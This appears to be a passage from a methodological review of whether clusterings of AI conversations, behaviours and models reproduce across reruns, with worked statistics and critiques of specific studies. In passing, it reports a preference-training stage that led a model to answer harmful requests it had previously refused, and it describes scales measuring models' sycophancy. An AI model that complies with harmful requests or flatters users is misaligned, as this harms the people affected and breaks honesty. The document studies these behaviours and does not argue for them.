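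A direct test would be to give several retrained models the same inputs, cluster each model's activations separately, and calculate the ARI between the groupings. Repeating the clustering several times on each model would provide a baseline. If the average ARI were 0.60 between runs on one model and 0.55 between models, retraining would add little to the disagreement. If the average between runs on one model were 0.95 instead, most of the disagreement between models would come from retraining.

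## Do clusters of outputs and behaviours reappear when the pipeline is rerun?

Whether clusters reappear depends mostly on which step of the pipeline changes. With a new random seed, one published pipeline kept nearly every clustered text in its group, while another reproduced its clusters poorly. Language models that group raw text from scratch tend to return different categories each time.

### From conversations to named clusters

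Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described a pipeline that the AI company Anthropic built to learn how people use its chatbot, Claude. Many later analyses follow a similar pattern:

1. A language model writes a short description of each conversation, such as the task the user wanted done.
2. An embedding model computes an embedding of each description.
3. K-means groups the embeddings.
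4. A language model reads some conversations from each cluster and writes a title and a summary.
5. K-means and a language model together arrange the clusters in a hierarchy, from broad categories (writing assistance) to narrow ones (help with a dark comedy).

To protect privacy, Clio also drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts. A model then removes any cluster whose summary contains private information.

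Chance can affect almost every step. The conversations are usually a sample. The model in step 1 may word its description differently each time, so a request for help with a biology student's Python script could be described as "debug code" in one run and "analyse research data" in the next. The embedding step adds no randomness if the embedding model stays the same, but differences in wording still change the embeddings. K-means then starts from random centres. In step 4, the title depends on which conversations the model reads, so even an unchanged cluster can get a new title.

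With a minimum cluster size, a small change in membership can remove a cluster from the report. If the minimum were 100 conversations, a cluster with 103 in one run and 98 in the next would appear only in the first report.

### What Clio's 94% measures

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic chat transcripts, generated from a known list of broad categories, each containing narrower ones. Clio built its own narrow clusters from the transcripts and assigned them to the broad categories. It reconstructed the categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. This test measures recovery of the true categories and doesn't compare the clusters with those from a second run.

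High recovery of the broad categories limits how much two runs can disagree about those categories, but not how much they can disagree about narrower clusters. If each run puts 94% of the transcripts in the right broad category, the two must agree on the category of at least 88% of them. But suppose 100 transcripts are about coding, half in Python and half in JavaScript, and half of each concern bugs while the rest concern new features. One run could split them by language and another by task. Both runs would put every transcript in the right broad category, but the ARI between the two splits would be −0.01.

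The 88% also applies only to the synthetic transcripts. Real conversations don't come from a list of categories, and many could fit several.

Narrow clusters matter because Anthropic looks for misuse in them. Tamkin and colleagues report that Clio helped uncover a network of automated accounts that used Claude to write spam for search engines. They estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, so running Clio ten times to test whether such a cluster reappears would cost less than $500.

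### Ten answers to the same question

*Same Feedback, Different Answer* measures stability directly, using customer-support feedback from one private deployment. The researchers asked three questions: the top five reasons for giving feedback, the top three problems, and the most important feature requests. Each answer was a ranked list of themes, with a count and up to five example records per theme. They asked each question ten times, with the same records and settings, and compared every pair of valid answers.

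They tested three designs:

- In the **raw** design, a language model reads a summary of every record in a single call and forms its own groups.
- In the **hierarchical** design, ten calls each analyse a tenth of the records, and an eleventh call combines the results.
- In the **grounded** design, an agent looks up themes in a stored taxonomy, in which every record already has its categories.

To match themes between two answers, the researchers embedded the theme names and paired them one-to-one, accepting only pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.82. Their main measure is theme churn:

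$$d = 1-\frac{2M}{K_1+K_2}$$

where *K*₁ and *K*₂ are the numbers of themes in the two answers and *M* is the number of matched pairs. If both answers have five themes and three of them match, the churn is 0.4. For matched themes, the researchers also calculated volume disagreement, the difference between the two counts divided by the larger one. A theme with 40 records in one answer and 50 in the other has a volume disagreement of 0.2.

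In the first experiment, eight language models answered from 100 records using the raw design. Churn ranged from 0.616 for Claude Fable 5 to 0.877 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. With five themes per answer, a churn of 0.616 means that fewer than two reappear on average. The grounded agent gave the same themes in the same order, with the same counts, every time.

These systems ran on different language models, so the researchers also compared the three designs with Claude Opus 4.8 in all of them and 1,000 records:

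| Design | Theme churn | Volume disagreement | Change in example records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.765 | 0.244 | 0.448 |
| Hierarchical | 0.841 | 0.247 | 0.507 |
| Grounded | 0.104 | 0.000 | 0.461 |

Dividing the work into smaller pieces therefore didn't help. The prompt used in the raw and hierarchical designs already asked for consistency, with standard labels, stable boundaries and fixed tie-breaking rules, but the answers were still inconsistent. The example records changed about as much in all three designs, which is unsurprising when an answer can list only five of perhaps hundreds.

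The unstable designs scored well on a fourth measure, the stability of the ranking, because matched themes usually kept their order. But the measure needs at least two matched themes, and in the hierarchical design only 43 of 118 pairs of answers had that many. A good score can therefore be based on just the few themes that matched.

Larger collections may make the raw design less stable, though the evidence is weak. Churn for Claude Fable 5 rose from 0.552 with 100 records to 0.623 with 1,000 and 0.726 with 5,000. The last figure is based on only three valid answers per question, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.197 to 1. The grounded agent's churn was 0.013, 0.148 and 0.033 on the same collections.

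Some of the measured churn comes from wording. "Slow loading" and "poor performance" may describe the same complaints but fall below the similarity threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.76 reduced Fable's churn on 100 records from 0.552 to 0.357, and raising it to 0.90 increased churn to 0.812, so a churn figure is hard to interpret without knowing the matching rule. The threshold hardly affects the grounded agent's churn because the agent repeats stored names almost word for word. The agent was still more stable than Fable at every threshold and collection size tested, so wording doesn't explain the whole difference between them.

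### What a frozen taxonomy leaves untested

The grounded agent achieves perfect agreement on counts largely because the system assigned the records to themes before anyone asked a question, and the agent only has to look the numbers up. Its remaining churn comes from choosing different themes to report.

The researchers did not test rebuilding the taxonomy, and they acknowledge that doing so could move the instability to that earlier stage. If two rebuilt taxonomies differed as much as two raw answers do, each would still give consistent answers on its own. A company could then see a steady list of top complaints for months and a very different list after a rebuild, even though what its customers wrote had not changed.

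A direct test would build the taxonomy several times from the same records, assign every record to a theme under each version, and calculate the ARI between the assignments. The repeated builds would also show which themes return every time and are therefore worth keeping permanently on a dashboard.

Freezing the categories also makes new problems harder to see. If customers start complaining about something the taxonomy doesn't cover, the system has to put those records in an old category or leave them out. This may be acceptable for routine counts, since months can't be compared if the categories keep changing, but it is a bigger drawback when looking for unknown failures. The study also measured only repeatability, so the frozen categories could be consistently wrong.

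### Changing one step at a time

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several steps of a clustering pipeline separately. They studied ERC-8004, a blockchain system in which AI agents register an identity and receive ratings. The researchers couldn't observe what the agents did, so they clustered the descriptions in the registration files, which show only what the agents claim to do.

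The researchers merged duplicate and near-duplicate descriptions, which left 13,983 distinct descriptions for 98,702 agents. They embedded these, compressed the embeddings to five dimensions with UMAP (a randomized method that tries to keep similar items close together), and clustered them with HDBSCAN. This produced 58 clusters and left 27.0% of the descriptions unassigned.

They then repeated the compression and clustering with four other seeds. Among descriptions that had a cluster in both runs, the average ARI was 0.969. When they included the unassigned descriptions, the average fell to 0.705, mostly because some descriptions were assigned to a cluster in one run but not in the other.

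These two figures can be far apart. Suppose a run on 100 texts produces two clusters of 35 and leaves 30 texts as noise. In a second run, five texts from each cluster become noise, and five texts that were noise join each cluster. The 60 texts that are clustered in both runs are grouped the same way each time, so their ARI is 1. If noise counts as a third group, the ARI for all 100 texts is 0.52. The first figure is useful for judging the cores of the clusters, but someone who wants to know whether a particular text will keep its label needs the second.

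Changing the algorithm had a much larger effect than changing the seed. When Xiong and colleagues used k-means with 58 clusters, the ARI with their original clusters was only 0.304.

The final report used 12 broad categories, such as trading or security, and these were more stable than the clusters. The category matched for 94.3–98.9% of the descriptions between seeds and for 80.5% between HDBSCAN and k-means. This test is fairly lenient because each new cluster took the category that most of its members had in the original analysis. It can't show whether a person labelling the new clusters from scratch would have chosen the same 12 categories.

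The ARI also counts each description once, however many agents share it. The most common template, for a trading bot, covers 49,187 agents, half of the total. If that one description changed category, the ARI would barely move, but the reported shares would be very different. The researchers reduced this risk by checking the 50 most common descriptions by hand, and they replaced the cluster's label for 19 of them.

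A second study shows why the effect of any other change should be compared with the effect of a new seed. Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite (2026), in *TRACE*, clustered work practices from software engineering papers rather than AI behaviours, but their pipeline is similar. A language model rewrote 2,258 practices as plain sentences, k-means grouped the embedded sentences into 56 clusters, and language models sorted the clusters into broader families.

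The researchers then changed one choice at a time, gave each new cluster the family most common among its members, and counted how many practices kept their original family:

| What changed | Practices that kept their family |
|---|---|
| Number of clusters (75 instead of 56) | 72.7% |
| K-means starting centres | 71.4–71.8% |
| Number of clusters (45 instead of 56) | 70.5% |
| Algorithm (hierarchical, Ward's method) | 68.7% |
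| Embedding model | 65.7% |
| Algorithm (hierarchical, average linkage) | 55.2% |

The lowest possible score is about 43%, because one family, peer review, contains 43.0% of the practices. Assigning every practice to peer review would score that much without using any other information. On a scale where 43% counts as 0 and full agreement as 1, the rerun with the new embedding model scores 0.40 and the rerun with the new starting centres scores 0.50.

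With the new embedding model, 34.3% of the practices changed family. More than 28% changed family when only the starting centres were different, so the new embedding model may have added only about six percentage points.

The clusters were much less stable than the families, with an ARI of 0.27–0.31 between the original k-means run and runs from other starting centres. The ARI for ERC-8004 was far higher, at 0.969, although both studies changed only a seed. Several differences could explain the gap. HDBSCAN leaves doubtful points out, and the 0.969 covers only points with a cluster in both runs, whereas k-means assigns every sentence to a cluster. Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite also asked for one cluster per 40 sentences, which may be more clusters than the data naturally contain. Whatever the explanation, a good result for one pipeline is weak evidence that another will be stable under a new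 seed.

The last step, in which a language model sorts clusters into families, adds its own variation. Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite had two models each do this five times, showing them a random 80% of the clusters in random order. The average ARI between sorts was 0.58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.54 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, fairly close to what *AgentGrad* reported for repeated groupings by a language model. Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite therefore used a consensus of the five sorts.

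The two models' consensus groupings had eight and nine families. The researchers arranged both sets under the same five principles, but only 61% of the practices fell under the same principle in both. No principle's share of the total changed by more than 5.2 percentage points, because about as many practices moved into each principle as moved out. Stable percentages in a report are therefore weak evidence that the underlying groups have the same members.

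### Clusters of behaviour

Clusters of behaviour are often used to make diagnoses, so it matters whether the same object gets the same diagnosis when the pipeline is rerun. In *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable*, Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026) clustered problems that language models had failed to solve, to find out which failures another attempt might fix. They compared the probabilities that the model and an earlier version of it gave to each token, ignoring the text of the failed attempts. From these probabilities they calculated three features: how widely the two versions diverge along the reasoning, how concentrated the divergence is, and how much a higher sampling temperature (which makes token choices more random) would change the model's behaviour at the point of greatest divergence.

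One study divided 1,625 failed problems into four clusters with k-means. The original run started from centres taken from a rule-based classification, which could have shaped the result. To test this, the study repeated the clustering from 50 random starts and matched the new clusters to the original ones with Hungarian matching. Each time, it also placed 251 failures of another model, R1-Distill, in the new clusters.

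In the original analysis, 82.9% of R1-Distill's failures fell in one cluster, which the researchers interpret as widespread disruption of the model's reasoning. Over the 50 restarts, the largest cluster held 79.9% of the failures on average, and never less than 71.3%. In 42 restarts, it was the same cluster as in the original analysis. The finding that this model's failures are mostly alike is therefore solid, but in the other eight restarts an analyst would have diagnosed them differently.

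The figure of 42 out of 50 concerns only one model's largest cluster. An ARI over all 1,625 problems would show whether the four clusters as a whole reappeared. The restarts also reused the same failed attempts. The researchers sampled ten attempts per problem, and ten new ones could give different features.

How much the clusters' stability matters depends on how they are used. The rule Islah and colleagues propose for choosing between ways to rescue a failed problem uses the three features directly, so it would work the same if the clusters changed. Their method for identifying what kind of training a model had does depend on the clusters, because it uses the share of the model's failures in each one. It is 84.3% accurate, compared with 64.3% for always guessing the more common kind.

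Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, relied on human judgement to check their clusters. They looked for behaviours that OLMo 2, an open language model, had acquired in a training stage that uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They measured the difference in activations between the model's answers before and after this stage for each test prompt, and between the preferred and rejected answers for each training pair. They then clustered prompts and training pairs by how closely these differences aligned.

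In one cluster, the model learned to use bold headings, and in another, it gave longer replies to greetings. A third contained harmful requests that the model had refused before this training stage but answered afterwards. Some of these requests also included a harmless instruction, such as a word limit.

To test whether the clusters were reproducible, the researchers reviewed by hand eight random samples of 500 prompts and 500 training pairs each. They show four of the samples and report that the same clusters appear in all four. This is encouraging, but they give no agreement score, and people who know which groups to look for will find them more easily. The samples shown also leave out prompts and training pairs whose similarity to anything else never exceeded 0.4, which removes many of the doubtful cases. Rare behaviours could easily be missing from every sample, since one that occurs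 in 1 of 500 prompts would contribute a single prompt per sample on average, too few to form a cluster.

Xiao and Aranguri's follow-up experiments are better evidence that the behaviours are real. The trained model wrote about 34 tokens in reply to a greeting, up from 20 before training, and used about six times as many bold markers. When they removed the 30,000 training pairs most closely linked to the harmful behaviour and retrained the model, harmful answers fell by 63%. This result would hold even if another clustering had missed the behaviour.

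*StereoTales* checked its language groups by bootstrapping the list of harmful associations. The group of French, Italian and Dutch survived, as did a weaker pairing of Spanish and Portuguese. But the bootstrap kept the stories behind the list fixed, so it tested only part of the pipeline. Each of the 23 models had written one story per prompt, or 2,844 stories per language.

New stories could change which associations are on the list, because each one must pass several thresholds. It has to be statistically significant and at least twice as common as expected. An association that is 2.1 times as common as expected in one set of stories might be 1.9 times as common in the next and drop out. An association also counts as harmful only if the median rating from about eight people is at least 4 out of 5, so other raters could change the list too. The bootstrap is good evidence that the group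 of French, Italian and Dutch doesn't depend on a few particular associations, but testing whether the group reappears when the pipeline is rerun would require new stories.

### Grouping answers by meaning

In all these pipelines, variation between repeated answers is a nuisance. Semantic entropy uses it as a signal. The idea is that a language model which gives answers with different meanings to the same question is probably unsure and more likely to be wrong. To calculate it, the analyst samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and takes the entropy of the group sizes:

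$$H=-\sum_{C}P(C)\log P(C)$$

where *P*(*C*) is the share of answers in group *C*. If all 11 answers mean the same, the entropy is 0. Groups of 8, 2 and 1 give 0.76, and 11 different answers give the maximum of 2.40.

The usual way to group answers is with a natural language inference model, which predicts whether one text implies another. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Entropy*, found that this fails for computer code, because these models can't reliably tell apart programs that do different things and so put most programs in a single group. Rerunning this clustering would give very similar groups, but they would still be useless for finding errors.

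Bouchard and colleagues instead grouped programs by using a language model to judge whether two programs would produce the same output for every valid input. Running the code confirmed 93–97% of the pairs that the model had labelled equivalent. They tested the groupings on 1,711 programming problems in three languages, with five language models writing the code. In 11 of the 15 combinations of model and language, a score based on these groupings ranked correct programs above incorrect ones better than any other method tested.

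Comparing every pair of answers takes many calls to the judge, so Bouchard and colleagues form the groups greedily. The first answer starts a group and becomes its representative. Each later answer joins a group if the judge labels it equivalent to that group's representative, and otherwise starts a new one.

The result can depend on the order of the answers. Suppose the judge labels A and B equivalent, and B and C equivalent, but not A and C. If A comes first, B joins its group and C starts another, giving an entropy of 0.64. If B comes first, A and C both join its group and the entropy is 0. The same answers and judgements can therefore make the model look either unsure or certain.

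If programs A and B give the same output for every input, and so do B and C, then A and C must as well. A judge that matches A with B and B with C, but not A with C, has therefore always made a mistake. With a perfect judge, the order in which programs are compared wouldn't matter. In ordinary language, the same pattern can occur without a mistake, because "around 1900", "the early 1900s" and "about 1908" can each seem close enough to the next without the first and last meaning the same.

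Bouchard and colleagues always start with the answer the language model gives when it picks the most likely token at each step. This fixes the first representative but not the order of the ten sampled answers after it. An analyst can measure the effect of this order by having the judge compare all 55 pairs once, storing the results, and repeating the greedy procedure in many random orders. If the entropy changes a lot between orders, the stored results also show which contradictory judgements are responsible.

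## Do AI models fall into stable groups?

Some models from the same developer are reliably alike. But published groupings depend heavily on which models the researchers included, and few studies have tested how much.

### Few models, many measurements

To cluster whole models, researchers first turn each one into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises its behaviour. The numbers can be test scores, questionnaire answers or embeddings of text. The vectors in *Diverse by Reasoning* come from the 25 models' written reasoning about maths, science, planning and similar subjects. None of the 350 questions was about forecasting, the task for which the researchers wanted the groups. They turned the reasoning *r*ᵢⱼ of model *j* on question *i* into an embedding of 1,024 numbers, *E*(*r*ᵢⱼ), and averaged over the questions:

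$$b_j=\text{Norm}\left(\frac{1}{350}\sum_{i=1}^{350}\text{Norm}\bigl(E(r_{ij})\bigr)\right)$$

Norm rescales a vector to length 1, so every answer counts equally. The average preserves habits that a model has on all kinds of questions, but it can hide habits that appear on only one kind.

These studies usually have far more measurements than models. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) studies how safety findings carry over between similar models. Even that study compared only 82 models, on 2,622 prompts.

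With so few models, a clean boundary between groups is no evidence that the groups are real. If each model has *d* measurements and there are at most *d* + 1 models, a flat boundary can separate any group from the rest, barring coincidences such as three models lying exactly on a line. For example, with 25 models and 1,024 measurements each, a flat boundary could separate the models whose names start with A to M from all the others.

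### Eleven models in groups of 1, 6 and 4

In *Sustainability via LLM Right-sizing*, Haase, Mendling and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models ten office tasks, such as summarising a text or drafting an email. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 10 on ten criteria, including usefulness and accuracy. The researchers averaged the scores over the tasks and ran k-means with K set to three. GPT-4o was alone in the top group, with six models in the middle and four in the bottom group.

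GPT-4o was both the judge and the only member of the best group. Two other models also scored the answers, but the three judges agreed poorly, with an intraclass correlation below 0.5 (1 is perfect agreement), so Haase and colleagues used only GPT-4o's scores in the main analysis. They report that GPT-4o didn't favour itself disproportionately compared with the other judges. But because the judges agreed so poorly, another judge's scores could easily produce different groups.

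Each model also has a lot of influence when there are only 11. On the published averages, the reported groups are the best k-means solution for K = 3. But without GPT-4o, the best three groups are:

- Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini
- Gemma 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.3
- DeepSeek-R1, Mistral Nemo and Qwen 2.5

Llama 3.3 has moved from the bottom group to join two models from the middle group, although its scores did not change. This grouping gives a total squared distance to the group centres of 0.66, compared with 0.71 if Llama stays in the bottom group and the middle group splits without it.

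Without GPT-4o, clustering the other ten models with K = 2 recovers the original groups of six and four. GPT-4o had formed a group by itself, so K = 3 had split the other ten into only two groups. The split between the six and the four is therefore more robust to removing GPT-4o than the three-group solution as a whole.

### Resampling questions and resampling models

*Diverse by Reasoning* is one of the few studies of whole models to report a stability score. K-means divided its 25 models into groups of 12, 8 and 5. The researchers chose three groups, although two had a better silhouette score, because they wanted one representative of each group to vote on forecasts and two voters often tied. Two voters tied on 72 of the 100 questions in one forecasting benchmark, compared with 28 to 32 for three voters, depending on the clustering algorithm.

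The average Jaccard similarity over 500 resamples of the questions was 0.767. If two models left the group of 12 and one left the group of 5, and all three joined the group of 8, the average would be 0.79. Random groups of the same sizes would average about 0.3. The groups are far more stable than random groups, but a typical resample moves a few models from one group to another. The average could also hide one unstable group, since similarities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.45 would give almost the same figure.

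**Resampling questions** tests whether the groups depend on which questions were asked. Drawing 350 questions with replacement leaves out about 37% of them each time and repeats some of the others. If the groups change a lot, the researchers need more questions or have too many groups. But every resample contained the same 25 models and reused the same written reasoning, so the score doesn't measure how the groups would change with other models or with new answers from the same ones.

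**Resampling models** would test whether two models stay together when the others change. It is better to leave out a few models at a time, cluster the rest, and calculate the ARI for the models present in both analyses than to draw 25 models with replacement. With replacement, only about 16 different models would appear on average, and copies of the same model would look like a very tight cluster.

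This test matters most when a group has only one member. In *Diverse by Reasoning*, hierarchical clustering with K = 3 put xAI's Grok 4.3 in a group by itself. Leaving Grok out would force the algorithm to find a third group among the other 24 models, as happened with GPT-4o above. Resampling questions never removes Grok, so its group could look perfectly stable.

Neither method gives a margin of error for future models, because researchers choose models that are popular, affordable or new rather than sampling them at random. In *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, Bosnjakovic (2026) explicitly generalises to similar questions but not to unseen models. Leaving models out can show that a grouping is fragile, but it can't rule out that a future model will form a group of its own.

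### Do the groups follow developers?

A natural way to group models is by developer. The labels aren't arbitrary, and researchers don't have to choose the number of clusters, K. They only have to check whether models from the same developer are more alike than models from different developers.

Whether models fell into stable groups varied a lot between developers in Affonso (2026), *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. Affonso had 25 models from seven developers play 38 economic games, including the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Affonso then compared the words the models used to explain their moves and calculated a silhouette score, grouping the models by developer.

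The overall score was 0.001, so models barely grouped by developer. Anthropic's models averaged 0.48, which corresponds to being about half as far from each other as from other developers' models. OpenAI's averaged −0.60, which corresponds to being 2.5 times as far. Models from different developers were on average 1.33 times as far apart as models from the same developer, but this difference came from Anthropic's models, and without them the ratio fell to 1.0.

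Anthropic's models look less uniform when measured by how often they cooperated. The four larger models cooperated 69.0–71.5% of the time, and the two small Haiku models 39–40%. OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5% to 53.7% and Google's from 8.3% to 56.8%. Part of the gap between Anthropic's models may come from differences in how they were tested. The larger models played each game once against each opponent, and all their opponents were scripted. The Haiku models also played against other language models and repeated each match five times.

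Bosnjakovic looked for a consistent order of developers instead of compact groups. The study had 18 models complete short scenarios by choosing one of five options. Fourteen of its scales had a clearly worse end, such as sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). On each scale, Bosnjakovic ranked the five developers with complete data and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated:

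$$W=\frac{12\,S}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

Here *m* is the number of scales, *n* is the number of developers, and *S* is the sum of squared differences between each developer's total rank and the average total. The result was 0.527, equivalent to an average correlation of 0.49 between the rankings on each pair of scales. Anthropic had the best average rank (1.64) and Meta the worst (4.50).

This is good evidence of some consistency, though the *p*-value of 6 × 10⁻⁶ overstates its strength. The calculation treats the 14 scales as independent, but five measure kinds of sycophancy and two measure the same tendency to present unequal arguments as equally strong. The second of those two used new questions and a reversed scale, and it ranked all five developers in the same order as the first. That is a useful replication, but it shouldn't count as an independent trait.

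A consistent order doesn't require tight groups. On most scales, the spread between developers' averages was 0.84 to 2.09 times the typical spread between models from the same developer. If developers made no difference, chance variation in averages of three models each would still produce a ratio of about 0.58. Developers therefore seem to matter, but knowing a model's developer is a poor substitute for testing the model itself.

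Meta's position also depended partly on one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Leaving it out moved Meta from last place to third on two of the scales, although Meta stayed last on three others. Bosnjakovic tested each model only once on each scale, so the study can't show how much the scores would vary if the tests were repeated.

A third study appears to show clear families. *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* (Jukiewicz, 2025) had 18 models grade 6,081 answers from a programming course as incorrect (0), almost correct (0.5) or correct (1). Hierarchical clustering by how strongly the models' grades correlated gave six groups. Five each contained models from a single developer, and OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 models were in separate groups. The sixth combined two outliers, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5.

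Jukiewicz also ran k-means on how often each model gave each grade. The silhouette score peaked at about 0.5 for six clusters, and the paper describes these clusters as consistent with the first six. The published counts make this hard to believe:

| Model | Grade 0 | Grade 0.5 | Grade 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 4,186 | 264 | 1,631 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 1,281 | 2,207 | 2,593 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 3,579 | 798 | 1,704 |
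| DeepSeek Chat | 1,956 | 2,729 | 1,396 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3,508 | 557 | 2,016 |

The two outliers graded in nearly opposite ways, so their grades give k-means no basis for grouping them. DeepSeek Reasoner's counts are more than six times as far from DeepSeek Chat's as from GPT-5 nano's. Some of the descriptions are also wrong. The paper says that the GPT-5 group gave very few zeros, but GPT-5 itself gave 2,893, or 48% of its grades.

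The correlations are more convincing. They reached 0.80–0.89 among the three GPT-5 models, near the top of the range for all pairs (0.55–0.89). With over 6,000 answers, the standard error of a correlation of 0.8 is about 0.005 if the answers are independent. Resampling the answers would therefore hardly change the hierarchical groups, but it wouldn't show whether the groups depend on the choice of the 18 models.

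### Stable profiles without stable groups

Researchers can also repeat the underlying measurements. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven psychological questionnaires, five times each in Chinese and five times each in English. Most models gave closely matching answers across repeats. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini were among the most consistent, and Kimi K2 was less consistent. Answers varied much less between repeats of one model than between different models, so they could be used to identify which model had given them.

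This means that each model has a fairly stable profile under the same test conditions, not that the nine models fall into groups. If an analyst clustered all 90 sets of answers, the clearest clusters would probably be the ten sets from each model, or the five from each model in each language. Treating the 90 sets as 90 separate models would make any larger grouping look far better supported than it is.

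Here too, some related models were more alike than others. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the closest pair, and the two GPT-5.4 models were broadly alike, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite were far apart. Flash gave no valid answer 16.8% of the time, compared with 1.9% for Flash-Lite. Shao and colleagues included missing answers in their clustering because they weren't randomly distributed. Dropping them would have removed one of the clearest differences between the two Gemini models.

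Anthropic's models were close together in this study, in Affonso's comparison of wording and on several of Bosnjakovic's scales, although Claude Haiku 3.5 graded differently from the others. OpenAI's models were spread out in the games, but those in the GPT-5 family graded alike. The evidence suggests that some families of models are similar, but it doesn't support a general rule that the developer determines the group.

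### Six personas from nine models

Li, Li and Wan (2025), in *Analyzing Cognitive Differences Among Large Language Models*, looked for types of worldview. They had 28 models rate their agreement with 640 statements about society and scored each model on four outlooks: hierarchy, egalitarianism, individualism and fatalism. They used latent profile analysis, a mixture model in which each component represents a type of respondent, and reported six "personas", such as the "Disillusioned Egalitarian" and the "Detached Analyst".

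The personas come from only nine of the 28 models. Three personas contain one model each, and the other three contain two each. Li and colleagues tried two to six components and chose six because it had the lowest BIC, a score that penalises extra parameters. Six was the highest number they tried, so seven or eight might have had an even lower BIC.

BIC is unreliable with so little data. The paper's mixture model has 89 parameters to estimate from 36 scores. Each of its six components has four means and ten variances and covariances, and there are five free weights. A component can also centre on a single AI model and shrink its variance towards zero, which makes the likelihood grow without limit, and no fixed penalty can offset that. Software usually prevents this by setting a minimum variance, but the chosen minimum can affect the number of personas.

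The published scores also show that some of the boundaries are arbitrary. Llama 3.3 shares the "Competitive Centrist" persona with DeepSeek-V3, while GPT-4o is a "Structured Institutionalist". Yet Llama is almost equally distant from DeepSeek (0.081) and GPT-4o (0.082), and rounding alone could reverse which is closer.

The differences between the models' answers may still be real and repeatable. To test the personas, the researchers could run the same analysis on all 28 models, allow more than six components, and check whether the original nine models are still grouped the same way.

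### Testing groups on the data that formed them

Researchers often test whether the groups they find differ significantly. Haase and colleagues used analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with those inside them. Their three groups explained 88% of the variance in usefulness, with *p* < 0.001. But the test is circular because they had formed the groups from the same usefulness scores with k-means, which is designed to make groups differ as much as possible.

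Circular tests find large differences even where there are no groups. If k-means divides a large number of scores that follow a single bell curve into three clusters, the clusters explain 81% of the variance. With 11 models, an ordinary analysis of variance with that result would give a *p*-value of about 0.001. The comparison is reasonable here because most of the ten criteria rise and fall together, so the models lie roughly along one scale of quality. Haase and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm maximises separation and call their tests descriptive, but they also wrongly describe them as "strong evidence" of meaningful differences.

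Selective inference corrects the *p*-value by taking the search for groups into account. An ordinary test asks how often chance would produce a difference *D* at least as large as the observed one, *d*. The corrected test considers only those data sets in which the algorithm would have found the same groups:

$$p_{\text{sel}}=P\bigl(D\ge d \mid \text{the algorithm returns the same groups}\bigr)$$

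To find these data sets, the analyst takes the real data, moves two groups closer together or further apart along the line between their centres, and works out the distances at which the algorithm would still return them. Suppose the centres are 3 standard errors apart on one measurement, which gives an ordinary *p*-value of 0.0027. If the algorithm returns these groups only when the centres are at least 2.5 standard errors apart, chance produces such a distance with probability 0.0124. The corrected *p*-value is 0.0027/0.0124, or 0.22, so the difference is no longer surprising.

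Statisticians have developed such corrections for k-means and hierarchical clustering. The corrections usually assume normally distributed noise of a known size, and that size is hard to estimate from 11 models. A significant result also doesn't prove that the groups are discrete, because models that vary smoothly from weak to strong would also differ between the two ends.

Haase and colleagues could have split the tasks, forming the groups on five and comparing them on the other five, so that a lucky score on one task couldn't both create a group and confirm it. Splitting the models instead doesn't solve the problem. If the analyst forms groups on the first half of the models and assigns each model in the second half to the nearest centre, the assignment itself will make the new groups differ.

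*Diverse by Reasoning* avoids the circularity by using separate questions to test whether its groups are useful. The most typical model from each of the three k-means groups voted on 200 forecasting questions from two benchmarks. Their combined vote scored 0.302 on one benchmark, compared with 0.296 for all 25 models voting together, and got 81 out of 100 questions right on the other, compared with 80 for all 25.

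These gains are too small to be strong evidence for the groups. On the first benchmark, changing the rule for breaking ties could shift the three models' score by up to 0.052, far more than their lead of 0.006. About 17% of randomly drawn panels of three did at least as well as these three on each benchmark. The groups from hierarchical clustering gave mixed results, with 0.270 on the first benchmark and 83 out of 100 on the second. The clearest benefit was that running three models cost about 80% less than running 25, but a random panel of three would have been cheaper still.

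## What happens to a system's risk profile when the groups are unstable?

A risk profile describes the risks a system poses, and it often includes a category that determines how the developer has to treat the system. If the category comes from clustering, it can change when the clustering is rerun, even though the system stays the same.

### How developers set risk categories today

Developers of the most advanced AI don't set their main risk categories by clustering. Many have published frontier safety policies, which explain how they test models for severe risks and how they will respond to the results. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares 12 of these policies. Nine use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. In OpenAI's policy, for example, a model reaches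 the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also requires measurable risk tiers defined by capabilities, though developers may add other measures, such as what a model tends to do.

In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) define tiers as categories of expected harm, each with a response fixed in advance. They would like developers to estimate how likely and severe the harm is. Most developers instead rely on capability tests because these are simpler and avoid uncertain estimates, but the tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do.

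In clustering, a model's category depends on which other models are in the analysis as well as on its own results, which is why Llama 3.3 changed groups when GPT-4o was left out. A fixed threshold uses only the model's own results, but measurement error can still push a model over it, so Caputo and colleagues require measurements precise enough to place a system in a tier.

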